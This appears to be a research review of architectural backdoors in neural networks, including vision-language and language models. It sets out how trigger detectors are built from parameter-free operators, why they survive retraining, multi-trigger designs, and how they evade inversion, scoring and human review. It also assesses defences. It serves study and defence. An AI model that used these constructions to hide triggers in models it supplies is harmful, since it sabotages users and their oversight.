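# Open problems in defending neural networks against architectural backdoors

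## Backdoors in a network's structure and the four unsolved problems of defence

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden function that does nothing on ordinary inputs but changes the network's output when a particular input pattern or condition, called the trigger, appears. Most backdoors that researchers have studied are stored in the numbers a network learns during training. An architectural backdoor is built into the network's structure, the fixed arrangement of operations that uses those numbers, so it can survive retraining from scratch, which replaces every learned number.

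*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private road whose owner wants software to read licence plates. A driver who uses the road often and wants to stay out of the records uploads a plate-reading model to a public library. The model works well, except that it reports a wrong number whenever a certain sticker is next to the plate. The owner downloads it, trains it further on local photographs, tests it and puts it into service. The tests don't reveal the backdoor because none of the test photographs contains the sticker.

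### What a model consists of

A model consists of weights, which are learned numbers, and a computational graph. The graph is the network of operations, and the data flowing between them, that turns the model's input into its output. Each operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a maximum, is called an operator.

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open file format that stores a model's computational graph together with its weights. Its documentation gives the example of the linear regression y = xa + c, whose graph contains two operators. MatMul multiplies the input x by a, and Add adds c to the result. If a and c are the weights, training adjusts their values until the predictions fit the data, but it never replaces an operator or adds a third. Within the file, ONNX keeps the operators separate from the weights. Microsoft's *graphs and ir*, a guide to the format, calls the operators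 "nodes" and the stored constants, including learned weights, "initializers".

The plate reader starts as source code that defines the model in a framework such as PyTorch, and somebody else usually wrote it. Langford and colleagues point out that small deviations from the published design are normal in such code. The version of ResNet18 (a standard image network) in PyTorch's hub differs from the original, and a popular community version differs from the hub's. Few users check for these differences, so an extra operator does not look out of place.

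The owner then trains the network, starting from random or downloaded weights, which an algorithm adjusts using the owner's photographs. An export tool writes the graph and the weights into a file. According to ONNX, the production environment then needs only a runtime, a program that executes the graph. A compiler may also translate the graph for a particular chip. It works on an intermediate representation (IR), a form of the computational graph between source code and machine code, and merges or replaces operators to make the model faster. Finally, a server loads the result and answers requests. By then the graph has existed in several versions, and people read the source code, which is the version furthest from the running service.

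### Three places for a backdoor

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute in the UK, divides backdoors into three types, according to whether the attacker changes the training data, the weights or the computational graph. In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples containing the trigger, often with a wrong label, to the training set, and the network learns to associate the trigger with the label. BadNets, an attack from 2017, is the standard example. In the second type, the attacker changes the weights directly.

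The difference between those two affects how an attacker gets in, but it matters less for removal, because poisoned data also produces a weight backdoor, one held in the values of the model's parameters. A defender can remove either kind, however well hidden, by discarding the weights and retraining on clean data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) presents a weight backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, given an assumption about computational hardness, but a defender who can retrain from scratch does not need to detect it. Retraining does not remove an architectural backdoor, though anyone who reads the graph closely enough can find the malicious operators.

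### The checkerboard detector

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, a June 2022 preprint by Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, introduced the first architectural backdoor. It was published in 2023 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The paper assumes an attacker who controls only the model definition, may use only common components, and has no control over the weights once the victim has the code.

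Their worked example is a version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, for images of 32 by 32 pixels. AlexNet's convolutional layers extract features from the image, a pooling layer averages those features into a grid of fixed size, and the final layers choose the class. The backdoor gives the pooling layer a second input that comes directly from the original image through a trigger detector, a few operators that compute whether the trigger is present. The pooling layer adds the detector's output to the pooled features. This output should be about zero on an ordinary image, so the network behaves as AlexNet does, but on an image with the trigger it is a very large number that overwhelms the features and ruins the prediction.

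The direct connection is essential to the design because no fixed test can detect the trigger once the image has passed through several convolutional layers whose weights the attacker cannot know in advance.

An early version of the detector looked for a 3 × 3 block of white pixels, and an unrelated white patch in a photograph could set it off. The improved version looks for a 3 × 3 checkerboard:

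$$A = \text{avgpool}(e^{\beta \cdot img} - \delta)^{\alpha} \cdot \text{avgpool}(e^{-\beta \cdot img} - \delta)^{\alpha}$$

Here *img* is the image, with pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), *avgpool* averages each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and α, β and δ are constants. The first factor is large where there are white pixels. The second uses the negative of the image, so it is large where there are black pixels. Their product is large only where white and black occur close together.

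A rough calculation shows that the detector responds to extreme contrast, which a checkerboard reliably supplies, and not to the checkerboard pattern itself. With the constants given for the early version (β = 1, δ = 1, α = 10) and the power applied to each pixel before averaging, a checkerboard of five white pixels and four black ones scores about 12,400, while an all-white block scores about 2. A straight edge, with six white pixels beside three black ones, scores nearly as high as the checkerboard, at about 11,200, because an average doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. Weaker contrast scores far less because of the tenth power, which is presumably why ordinary photographs seldom set the detector off.

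### How well it worked

Research on backdoors relies on two measures. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, its clean accuracy is 80%. If an attacker who wants every photograph labelled "car" then adds the trigger to all 1,000, and the model labels 950 of them "car", the attack success rate is 95%. A defender has to lower the attack success rate while preserving clean accuracy. A repair that cut attack success to 5% but also cut clean accuracy to 40% would have ruined the model.

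The checkerboard attack has no target class and succeeds whenever the network misclassifies a triggered image. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore reported accuracy on triggered images, where lower accuracy means a more successful attack. They trained the modified AlexNet in the normal way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the checkerboard in the corner of the image, the network's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, which is 10%. They then put the same detector into VGG-11, another image classifier, and compared it with BadNets and with a "handcrafted" attack, in which the attacker edits a trained network's parameters directly.

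| Attack on VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural (checkerboard) | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Each row shows the best of 50 training runs, not a typical one, because an attacker who controls the training could also pick the best. A model with no backdoor still misclassifies 22.2% of the triggered images, so if "success" means any wrong answer, an attack would score about 22.2% even if its backdoor had no effect.

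On these figures the architectural backdoor only matches BadNets, but the two differ once the defender retrains the model. The first test was fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights. Models trained on German traffic signs were trained further on Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data and BadNets faded slowly, but the architectural backdoor remained.

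For the harder test, Bober-Irizar and colleagues prepared a VGG-11 with each of the three attacks and checked that each attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Then, acting as the defender, they reset all the weights to random values and trained on a different task, recognising the faces of 12 celebrities. They repeated the training 50 times. The two weight backdoors no longer had any effect. The architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to chance when the trigger was present, roughly an eighth of the level without it, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. In their example model, every face with a checkerboard in the corner was classified as Will Smith.

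### Where the design fell short

The detector recognises one kind of pattern, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues gave no method for building detectors for others. The attacker also could not choose the output class, because a classifier's last layer treats all classes alike and the attacker cannot predict which class the backdoor's large numbers will produce after somebody else retrains the weights. For the conference version, the researchers built a variant that feeds the signal to only one chosen output. It produced the chosen class 100% of the time after retraining, but they concede that its unusual output layer is much easier to spot.

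The backdoor was also not certain to survive training. If the detector sometimes fires on clean training images, training can correct for it by teaching the other weights to copy the detector's output and subtract it. This happened with some of the paper's constructions. Langford and colleagues write that the 2022 design activated only some of the time and could be disabled during training. They add that it relied on operations that ONNX does not support, which could have prevented the plate reader from being exported.

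In their June 2022 preprint, Bober-Irizar and colleagues concluded that simple heuristics can protect against these backdoors in practice, and mainly suggested rejecting any network with a direct connection from input to output. In the conclusion of the conference version, they claimed only "some first principles for defences". Later attacks justify the more cautious wording. Langford and colleagues built detectors for arbitrary triggers without any learned parameters. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, applied architectural backdoors to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that answer questions about pictures. With the trigger in the question, these models refused to answer between 98.7% and 100% of the time, and clean accuracy did not change. The trigger in that test was the word "image",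 which ordinary users often type, so the result is stronger evidence that the mechanism works in large models than that it could be kept secret in them. In tests on image generators, the same team used a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to a Latin "o" as the trigger.

### Who could insert one

Whoever writes the model definition has the earliest chance to insert a backdoor. This could be someone who publishes code or an insider at the company that will use the model. Some developers use neural architecture search (NAS), in which an algorithm chooses the network's structure, and anyone who can tamper with the search can insert a backdoor, as in *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022). After training, anyone who controls the export tool or the compiler can add operators to a graph that was clean when the developer last looked at it.

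An attacker can also alter a finished model before it reaches the user. Briglia and colleagues assume a malicious provider, or someone else in the supply chain, who tampers with the model before its release and never touches the victim's data or servers. They observe that many legitimate models, including some from Microsoft and Salesforce, require users to run the provider's code to load them, so a request to do this is not a warning sign.

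### The four open problems

Childress and colleagues reviewed the available defences in July 2025 and listed four problems that remained open.

1. Attacks that combine several triggers still defeat current tools. Detectors tend to examine each part of the graph separately, and every part can look harmless by itself.
2. Nobody can yet perform formal repair on models with billions of parameters, that is, remove a backdoor and prove that the repaired model meets a stated specification. Beyond roughly ten million parameters, verification programs run out of time or give answers too imprecise to use.
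3. A backdoor can return through the build pipeline after a defender has cleaned the model. A proof about the source graph does not cover what a compiler does to that graph afterwards, so one round of checking is never enough.
4. Few benchmarks include insertion by compilers or by automated architecture search. Test suites mostly hand out finished models, whereas these attacks happen in the process that produces the model, and a realistic test would have to reproduce that process.

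The list is more reliable than some of the figures around it. Childress and colleagues say that Bober-Irizar and colleagues nearly eliminated the attack by removing the checkerboard branch, but the original paper contains no such experiment. Its section on defences covers how to recognise and reject a suspicious architecture, but not how to repair one.

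## Backdoors built from logic gates in the model definition

The checkerboard detector of Bober-Irizar and colleagues recognised only one kind of pattern and might not survive training. Langford and colleagues removed both limits by building detectors from logic gates, the components of digital circuits. Their attacker faces the same restrictions as in the checkerboard attack. The victim trains the model from scratch, checks its accuracy, runs it in a sandbox and looks through the code for obvious signs of tampering, such as an "if" statement that tests for a particular input.

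### How ordinary operators become gates

A logic gate takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. NOT swaps the two values, and AND returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. NAND ("not and") does the opposite of AND, so it returns 0 only if both inputs are 1. Langford and colleagues make a NAND gate from subtraction, addition and the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number and 0 for zero:

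$$\text{NAND}(a, b) = \text{sign}\big((1 - a) + (1 - b)\big)$$

If a and b are both 1, the sum is 0 and so is the result. In the other three cases the sum is 1 or 2, and the result is 1. The formula has no weights for training to change, so the gate gives the same four outputs in a network with random weights, a trained network, and a network retrained for another task.

An attacker can also make gates out of weights and biases, but retraining changes these values and the gates stop working. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a NOT gate is a single neuron with a weight of about −1 and a bias of about 1, so it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

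NAND is a universal gate, which means that a circuit of NAND gates can compute any function from a fixed number of bits to a single bit, including a trigger detector. Suppose the trigger is a row of four pixels, one white followed by three black. With white as 1 and black as 0, the detector has to return 1 for the input 1000 and 0 for the other fifteen combinations. It can do this by applying NOT to each of the last three values and combining the results with the first value using AND. Both NOT and AND can be built from NAND gates. A larger pattern needs more gates but works in the same way. Since a computer stores every image as zeros and ones, the method can detect any exact set of pixel values.

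The attack is harder to carry out with physical triggers because the detector needs exact pixel values. A trigger pasted into an image file keeps the values the attacker chose, but light, distance and the camera change the pixels of a sticker beside a licence plate. A detector for the sticker would have to accept a range of values, which raises the risk of firing on ordinary photographs. Langford and colleagues measured accuracy and speed only with the checkerboard, so their claim about arbitrary triggers depends on the construction and not on trials with many patterns.

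They did test imperfect detectors, whose output on ordinary images is close to zero but not exactly zero. They trained a normal ResNet18 to 92.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then loaded its weights into backdoored versions of the network. With an average detector error of 0.01, accuracy did not fall in any of the three designs. With an error of 0.1, it fell to 90.76% in one design and stayed level in the other two. The experiment also shows that an attacker can add a backdoor to a network that somebody else has trained.

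### Why retraining cannot remove the backdoor

Let f be the ordinary network, x its input, and d* a detector that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is not. The backdoored network is

$$f^*(x) = f(x)\,\big(1 - d^*(x)\big)$$

On an ordinary input, the second factor is 1, so f* gives the same output as f. A triggered input sets this factor to 0, which makes every class score 0. Training cannot restore the correct answer because the weights affect only f(x), which is still multiplied by 0.

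Adding correctly labeled triggered images to the training set would not help either. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the output. On a triggered image the output stays at zero whatever the weight's value, so the gradient is also zero and the network learns nothing from the image. Some of the checkerboard backdoors failed because other weights learned to subtract the detector's signal, but the zero gradient prevents that here.

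Langford and colleagues also explain how to get a clean 0 or 1 from a cruder detector d, which takes some value v whenever the trigger is present:

$$d^*(x) = \big(1 - \text{ReLU}(d(x) - v)\big)^{\alpha} \cdot \big(1 - \text{ReLU}(v - d(x))\big)^{\alpha}$$

ReLU is a standard operator that replaces negative numbers with zero. If d(x) equals v, both factors are 1. If d(x) is slightly above or below v, one factor is a fraction, and a large power α shrinks it almost to zero. The formula also requires d(x) to stay within 2 of v, an unstated condition. If d(x) is v + 3 and α is 10, the first factor is (−2)¹⁰, or 1,024, and the detector fires strongly on an image without a trigger. A detector made of exact gates returns only 0 or 1, so it always meets the condition and the argument holds.

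The proof covers only changes to the weights of f. A defender who finds the multiplication by 1 − d* can delete it, which removes the backdoor.

The February 2024 preprint supports its claim that the backdoor survives retraining with the argument above and tests on CIFAR-10. It does not contain the experiment that Childress and colleagues attribute to this work, in which the backdoor kept a 96.2% attack success rate after retraining on ImageNet, a large image collection.

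### Twelve types of backdoor

Langford and colleagues classify architectural backdoors by how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels, and what the attacker wants.

A constant-based detector stores fixed numbers in the graph that describe the pattern. An operator-based detector computes the numbers it needs while the model runs, for example by subtracting the input from itself to get 0. A defender who searches the graph for unusual constants will therefore miss operator-based detectors.

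The signal can take three kinds of path from the detector to the point where it takes effect. On a separate path, as in the checkerboard backdoor, the signal has its own connection and the rest of the network never processes it. On a shared path, the malicious operators act directly on the data passing through the network, so the graph has no extra branch to notice. On an interleaved path, the signal repeatedly leaves and rejoins the normal computation, with several partial detectors along the way, which makes the backdoor harder to find and remove.

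The attack can be targeted, so that the model gives an answer the attacker chose, or untargeted, so that the model merely fails. Combining the two kinds of detection, three paths and two goals gives twelve types of backdoor. The researchers built all twelve into ResNet18 models and trained the models on CIFAR-10.

| Detection and path | Added run time, targeted | Added run time, untargeted | Added lines of code, targeted / untargeted |
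|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-based, shared | 11,380% | 3.5% | over 100 / 6 |
| Operator-based, separate | 6.0% | 5.4% | 7 / 6 |
| Operator-based, interleaved | 7.7% | 8.0% | 20 / 22 |
| Constant-based, shared | 4.5% | 4.4% | over 100 / 8 |
| Constant-based, separate | 4.6% | 4.3% | 8 / 9 |
| Constant-based, interleaved | 6.2% | 6.4% | 16 / 15 |

Every type of backdoor tested had an attack success rate of 100% without reducing accuracy on clean data. A backdoored network and a normal one trained from the same random starting point finished with bit-for-bit identical weights. Testing accuracy on clean data or inspecting the weights therefore cannot reveal such a backdoor.

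Langford and colleagues report a median added run time of 5.4% across eleven types of backdoor, excluding a twelfth that made the model more than a hundred times slower. Including it raises the median to 5.7%. A defender would notice a delay this small only by timing the model against a clean copy on the same hardware. The twelfth type is so slow because it has to turn the network's internal features into features that later layers will map to the target class, and the work grows with the complexity of the data.

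### Whether people can find them

Since retraining doesn't help, someone has to find the malicious operators. Langford and colleagues tested whether people could do this with 11 participants from one university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. Childress and colleagues wrongly describe them as "professional reviewers".

In the first part of the study, participants looked at pairs of models, with one minute for each model, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. They did not know that some models contained backdoors. When only one model in a pair had a backdoor, they chose it 12 times out of 36. Across all pairs, the main reasons they gave for their choices were simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

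The researchers then explained what a backdoor does, warned participants that the next models might contain one, and allowed two minutes per model. The paper's main result is that participants found 37% of the backdoors, but its counts do not agree. The rows of the results table add up to 11 successes in 30 attempts on backdoored models, which is 37%, although the total printed below them is 10. The text gives the result as 10 out of 55, or 18%, but 25 of those attempts were on clean models. The figure of 11 out of 30 makes the most sense. Participants were unsure about half of their correct answers, and they suspected something harmless in 10 of the 25 attempts on clean models.

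Participants' success in finding a backdoor depended heavily on its design. They found the backdoors in ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 in 8 of 11 attempts, and those in the other four networks in 3 of 19.

Only one participant in eight found a backdoor placed at the very end of a GoogLeNet image classifier. It read the network's class scores and activated when an image had features common to three particular classes. It had no direct connection to the input, so the rule that Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested against such connections would not catch it. Another backdoor used several variables whose names all looked like the letter "x" but were Cyrillic or Coptic characters. The code appears to overwrite a single variable on each line, but the computer stores several, and the attack depends on that difference. The code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters, yet only one participant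 in six found the backdoor.

Experts can misread this kind of code too. Langford and colleagues published an example of a detector made of gates. The caption gives the trigger as 1110, but the code above it fires on 1000.

In 2026 Briglia and colleagues repeated the study with 14 practitioners, three of them from industry. Each received four files, containing clean and backdoored versions of two image-and-text models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. In the first 15 minutes, eight people preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL, ten preferred the backdoored BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP.

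That is one success in 28 attempts, against 11 in 30 in the earlier study. The studies used different backdoors and time limits, and both groups were too small to give a reliable rate. A real reviewer would have a harder task in one respect, because they would first have to find the right files in a large repository, whereas participants received them.

### Tracing the data and adding trainable layers

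Langford and colleagues propose several defences, most of them without measurements. The most promising one narrows the search for a backdoor. An attacker who does not know the weights can recognise a trigger only in data whose meaning does not depend on those weights. In a typical network, that means the raw input, the final output, and the features from any frozen layer, whose weights do not change during training. A defender can trace these data through the graph and check that nothing modifies them before they reach the first trainable layer. This leaves a few blocks to read closely instead of hundreds or thousands of lines. The search also has to include operators that come after the output, as the GoogLeNet backdoor shows.

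An attacker who does know the weights can escape this check. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) hid a detector inside the first layer of a language model, where learned weights had already transformed the text. They ran the trigger phrase through the finished model once, measured the values it produced at that point, and set the detector to look for them. Retraining can change these values, so the detector may stop working. Tracing therefore protects people who train from scratch better than people who use a downloaded model without retraining it.

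Another proposal is to put a small trainable layer before the suspect model and another after it. The first layer recalculates each pixel's colour with learned parameters, so the trigger no longer has the values the backdoor's detector is built to match. The researchers write in one place that this effectively disrupts the backdoors and preserves accuracy, but in another that it "partially" disables the backdoor and slightly reduces performance. They give no figures for either.

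This simple shield may not be enough. A layer that treats each pixel separately turns a two-colour checkerboard into another two-colour checkerboard, and a detector that responds to contrast may still fire. The layer after the model does nothing against f*(x), since it receives zeros for every triggered image and so always returns the same answer. As Langford and colleagues acknowledge, the backdoor also remains in the model, and the defence works only as long as nobody finds out which input now activates it.

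### Bans, blocklists and reading the graph

A precise detector needs several parameter-free operators in a row, so Langford and colleagues suggest banning such sequences. Some legitimate components, including the Mish activation function, also contain these sequences and would have to be exempted. The researchers do not report how many ordinary models the ban would reject. An attacker could also try to evade the ban with an interleaved path, which can place learned layers between the partial detectors.

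A blocklist of known gates is less likely to work. A random search found 1,067 exact ways to build a NAND gate from four operations, and 7,709 more that were nearly exact. The number of ways grows exponentially with the number of operations. A complete blocklist would also have to forbid multiplication and 1 − x, because they act as AND and NOT gates on zeros and ones.

The researchers also recommend reading the compiled graph, because a separate or interleaved path is easier to see there than in source code. The defender has to do this after all compiler optimisations, since an earlier check would not cover the version that runs. One common viewer, torchviz, draws only components that have parameters, and most architectural backdoors have none. Even a complete drawing can mislead, because part of the graph of YOLOv5, a harmless object detector, looks much like a backdoor.

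### Automated review and monitoring

On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored models from their user study, and two clean ones, to the free versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The first prompt asked whether anything looked suspicious, the second asked for a backdoor, and the third added a definition and an example. Bard identified three of the six backdoors with each of the first two prompts and two with the third. ChatGPT identified one across all three prompts, although the paper's main text gives its total as zero. Both chatbots also raised many false alarms. With the first prompt, ChatGPT flagged 59 harmless components across the eight models and Bard flagged 23.

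The paper's abstract concludes from this that language models outperform humans, but only Bard did so, and only on six files. Both chatbots are now obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Repeating the test with the same files would not be a reliable check, because the researchers published them and newer models may have trained on them. Küchler and colleagues class this kind of review as heuristic or probabilistic, meaning that it may find a backdoor but cannot prove that a model has none. This limit would remain even if language models did well on new files.

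Briglia and colleagues tried monitoring the model while it runs. Each layer of a network passes a set of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next layer, and the hidden states of neighbouring layers are usually similar. The backdoor they built adds a fixed set of numbers to the hidden state at one layer, which disturbs this similarity. They trained an anomaly detector on the similarity between successive layers for clean inputs, so the defender needs no examples of the trigger.

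On Qwen3-VL, the monitor flagged all 500 triggered questions and 2.6% of clean ones. On BLIP, it flagged 92.4% of 1,500 triggered inputs and 9.93% of clean ones. An alarm can also help a defender identify the trigger. On Qwen3-VL, the word that contributed most to the alarm was the trigger in 499 of 500 cases.

The monitor can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it cannot show before release that a model is safe. It also relies on changes in the hidden states, so it would miss a backdoor like f*(x), which multiplies the final scores by zero and leaves the hidden states unchanged. Briglia and colleagues add that an attacker could weaken the signal by making smaller changes across several layers.

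## Backdoors that depend on several triggers

The logic gates that detect one trigger can also combine several. Suppose a model contains n trigger detectors, d₁ to dₙ, each of which returns 1 when its own trigger is present and 0 when it is not. The backdoor fires when

$$d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n \geq t$$

and the attacker chooses t. If t is 1, any one of the triggers is enough. If t equals n, the input has to contain all of them. A threshold design lies between the two and needs, for example, three triggers out of five. The driver from the plate-reader example could use an "any" design with five different stickers, in case some fall off. An "all" design might need a sticker, a roof rack and a parking permit in the same photograph, so that nobody sets it off by accident.

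Researchers use the term "multi-trigger" for more than one of these designs. *Lethe* (2025), which presents a repair method for language models, uses it for an attack that needs all its triggers together. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues train models in which each trigger works by itself. A defence that succeeds against one design may fail against the other.

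### How many branches a defender has to remove

If each detector has its own branch in the computational graph and deleting the branch fixes its signal at 0, the attack still works as long as at least t of the n branches remain. The defender has to delete n − t + 1 branches to stop it. With five triggers, that means five branches for an "any" design, three for a three-of-five design and one for an "all" design.

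Deleting a branch can disable the backdoor or make it easier to trigger, depending on how the defender does it. An "all" design with three triggers might multiply their signals, giving d₁d₂d₃. Setting d₁ to 0 disables the backdoor, but removing d₁ from the product leaves d₂d₃, which needs only two triggers.

The formula also assumes that the defender attacks the branches rather than the operators that combine their signals. "All" and threshold designs need these operators, and cutting the operators' output disables the whole backdoor, however many triggers it has. An attacker with an "any" design can avoid this weakness by connecting each branch to the model's output separately. An interleaved path makes the combining operators harder to find.

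### What it costs to find the triggers

Suppose that a backdoor has three independent conditions, each met by 1 in 1,000 random inputs. The defender feeds the network random inputs and watches for strange behaviour.

If each of the three conditions produces its own visible signal, such as a small shift in the class scores, the defender can search for them one at a time. Finding the first takes about 1,000 tries. The defender then keeps the part of the input that caused the signal and varies the rest, which takes about 1,000 more tries for each of the other two conditions, or 3,000 in all. If the output changes only when all three conditions hold, the search takes about a billion tries (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). At 1,000 tries per second, the first search takes about three seconds and the second about eleven and a half days. A fourth condition would lengthen the second search to about 32 years.

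The same assumptions, without partial signals, give these figures for the three designs:

| Triggers needed | Average tries until the backdoor first fires | Branches to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 334 | 3 |
| Any 2 of 3 | 334,000 | 2 |
| All 3 | 1 billion | 1 |

An "all" backdoor is therefore hard to find but easy to break. With an "any" backdoor, the defender can easily find one trigger but doesn't know how many there are, so it is hard to know when to stop searching. If one trigger is left and 1 in 1,000 random tries would set it off, 3,000 more tries will miss it about 5% of the time. Real triggers are usually much rarer, so the last one is even harder to rule out.

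A backdoor learned from poisoned data can respond to only part of its trigger. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model, to give the wrong label to texts containing "James Bond". The full name produced the wrong label 86.76% of the time, "James" alone 42.73%, "Bond" alone 40.76%, and an unrelated name about 20%. A defender who tried single words would have noticed both halves. A detector made of exact logic gates, however, returns 0 until the pattern is complete. Results from learned backdoors may therefore make "all" designs look easier to find than they would be in a computational graph.

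### Where trigger inversion fails

Defenders rarely guess at random. Trigger inversion works backwards from a chosen output to the smallest input change that reliably forces it. Neural Cleanse is the standard example. For each class c, it looks for a change δ that moves ordinary inputs into that class. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\text{average loss}\big(f(x + \delta),\, c\big) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_1$$

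The first term is small when the model assigns the altered inputs to class c. The second measures the total size of the change, and λ sets the balance between the two. Every class has some δ that works, since a large enough change can turn any picture into a picture of something else. An unusually small δ for one class is the sign of a backdoor. If nine classes each require changing about 100 pixels and the tenth requires changing only 9, the tenth probably has a 3 × 3 trigger. Neural Cleanse converts this gap into an anomaly index and flags a model that scores above 2.

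The method follows gradients, and an "all" design can make the gradient zero. If the backdoor multiplies its signals, the derivative of the product d₁d₂d₃ with respect to d₁ is d₂d₃, which is 0 unless the other two triggers are already present. The search would have to find two triggers by chance before the gradient could guide it towards the third. Even if the search succeeded, δ would be larger because it would contain all three triggers, and it would stand out less from the δ found for other classes.

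Exact gates cause this problem even with one trigger, because the sign function in a NAND gate has zero gradient nearly everywhere. Extra triggers make the defender's job harder by the largest amount when the detectors are smooth, like the checkerboard detector.

In an "any" design, where each trigger works on its own, inversion can find one trigger and leave the others working. It returns only one δ per class, usually the easiest to find, so the defender has to delete that branch and run the search again. The outlier test may also fail if the triggers lead to different classes, because when six out of ten classes have a tiny δ, none of them stands out. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a generator makes a different trigger for each image, so inversion can't find a single δ that works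 across images.

In a threshold design, where any t of n triggers together activate the backdoor, one successful inversion uncovers t triggers. If the defender traces each of them to its branch and deletes that branch, n − t triggers remain, which is too few to activate the backdoor if t is more than half of n. In general, the defender needs n/t successful rounds of inversion and deletion, rounded down: one for a three-of-five design, two for two-of-five, and five for any-of-five. A high threshold makes the first inversion much harder but reduces the number of rounds needed.

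### Where scoring single components fails

Another approach tests the parts of the model one by one. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called ABS, which observes the effect of stimulating individual neurons to different levels while the model processes clean images. If a neuron looks suspicious, ABS tries to reconstruct a trigger to check whether the neuron belongs to a backdoor.

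A defender who already has a triggered input, perhaps from an alarm, can try the reverse and delete one component at a time to see whether the attack stops. The designs respond differently to the two tests:

| Design | Switch on one detector, no triggers present | Delete one branch, all triggers present |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Backdoor fires | Attack continues |
| Threshold (more than one trigger, but not all) | Nothing happens | Attack continues |
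| All | Nothing happens | Attack stops |

A threshold design passes both tests, so each of its branches looks harmless. The defender could test combinations, but their number grows quickly with the size of the combination. A graph with 1,000 candidate operators has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

Childress and colleagues call this type of backdoor a distributed or interleaved trigger and contrast it with two simpler ones, a single altered layer and a single inserted branch. Their examples fit this category only loosely. TrojanNet hides a second model in a keyed rearrangement of the weights, so it is a weight backdoor. An attack on graph neural networks adds connections to the network's input data. The gates of Küchler and colleagues are architectural, but Childress and colleagues describe a choice of three actions against other users, rather than a backdoor that needs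 three triggers.

Even a component with a high score may be needed for the model's normal behaviour. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied language models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters with a backdoor that switches the output language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in encoding the output language. The two groups shared between three and six heads (an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, measured as shared heads divided by all heads in either group). Deleting the shared heads would probably damage the model's normal use of language. An architectural backdoor in a separate branch is easier to delete without such damage, but one on a shared path has the same problem.

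### BadBone

BadBone is an "all" design with two conditions, one of which the victim supplies. It targets visual prompt learning, an efficient way to adapt a pre-trained image model (the backbone) to a new task. The user keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a "prompt", which in the main experiments is a coloured border 30 pixels wide around every image. The user then treats some of the model's original classes as the classes of the new task.

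The attacker supplies the backbone and can train similar prompts on similar data to adjust its weights, so that it misclassifies an image only if the image has both a learned prompt and the trigger, a white square of 10 × 10 pixels. With a ResNet50 backbone adapted to CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 98.66%, compared with 12.44% for a clean backbone. The victim's prompt does not have to match the attacker's. With ResNet18, the success rate was still 97.28% when the victim's prompt was a patch on the image instead of a border.

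Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves the model's usefulness, but two of their results would look odd to a user who knew the usual scores. The ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, fell from 76.15% to 72.03%. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adaptation was 91.04%, far above the 51.58% of a clean backbone, because the attacker had already trained it on CIFAR-10 images.

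To test whether the trigger works alone, the researchers added the white square to ImageNet images without a prompt. The attack success rate was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model. However, the backdoored ResNet50's reported error rate on these images is 24.16%, identical to the clean model's, even though it misclassifies about 28% of ordinary ImageNet images. The error rates for the other two pairs of models also match to two decimal places. The researchers may have measured the clean model twice by mistake, in which case the test is weak evidence that the backdoor stays dormant without the prompt.

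They then tried six defences. Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD are meant to detect a backdoor, and the other three are meant to remove it.

| Defence | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 6 | Rated all six clean, with anomaly indices from 1.03 to 1.45 |
| ABS | 6 | Rated all six clean |
| MNTD (50 classifiers trained on examples of clean and backdoored models) | 6 | At least 98% of the classifiers flagged each of two models; between 2% and 40% flagged each of the other four |
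| NAD | 6 | Attack largely survived; success on the targeted ResNet50 went from 98.66% to 99.10% |
| CLP | 1 | Stopped the attack; accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
| D-BR | 1 | Attack survived; accuracy fell to 13.94% |

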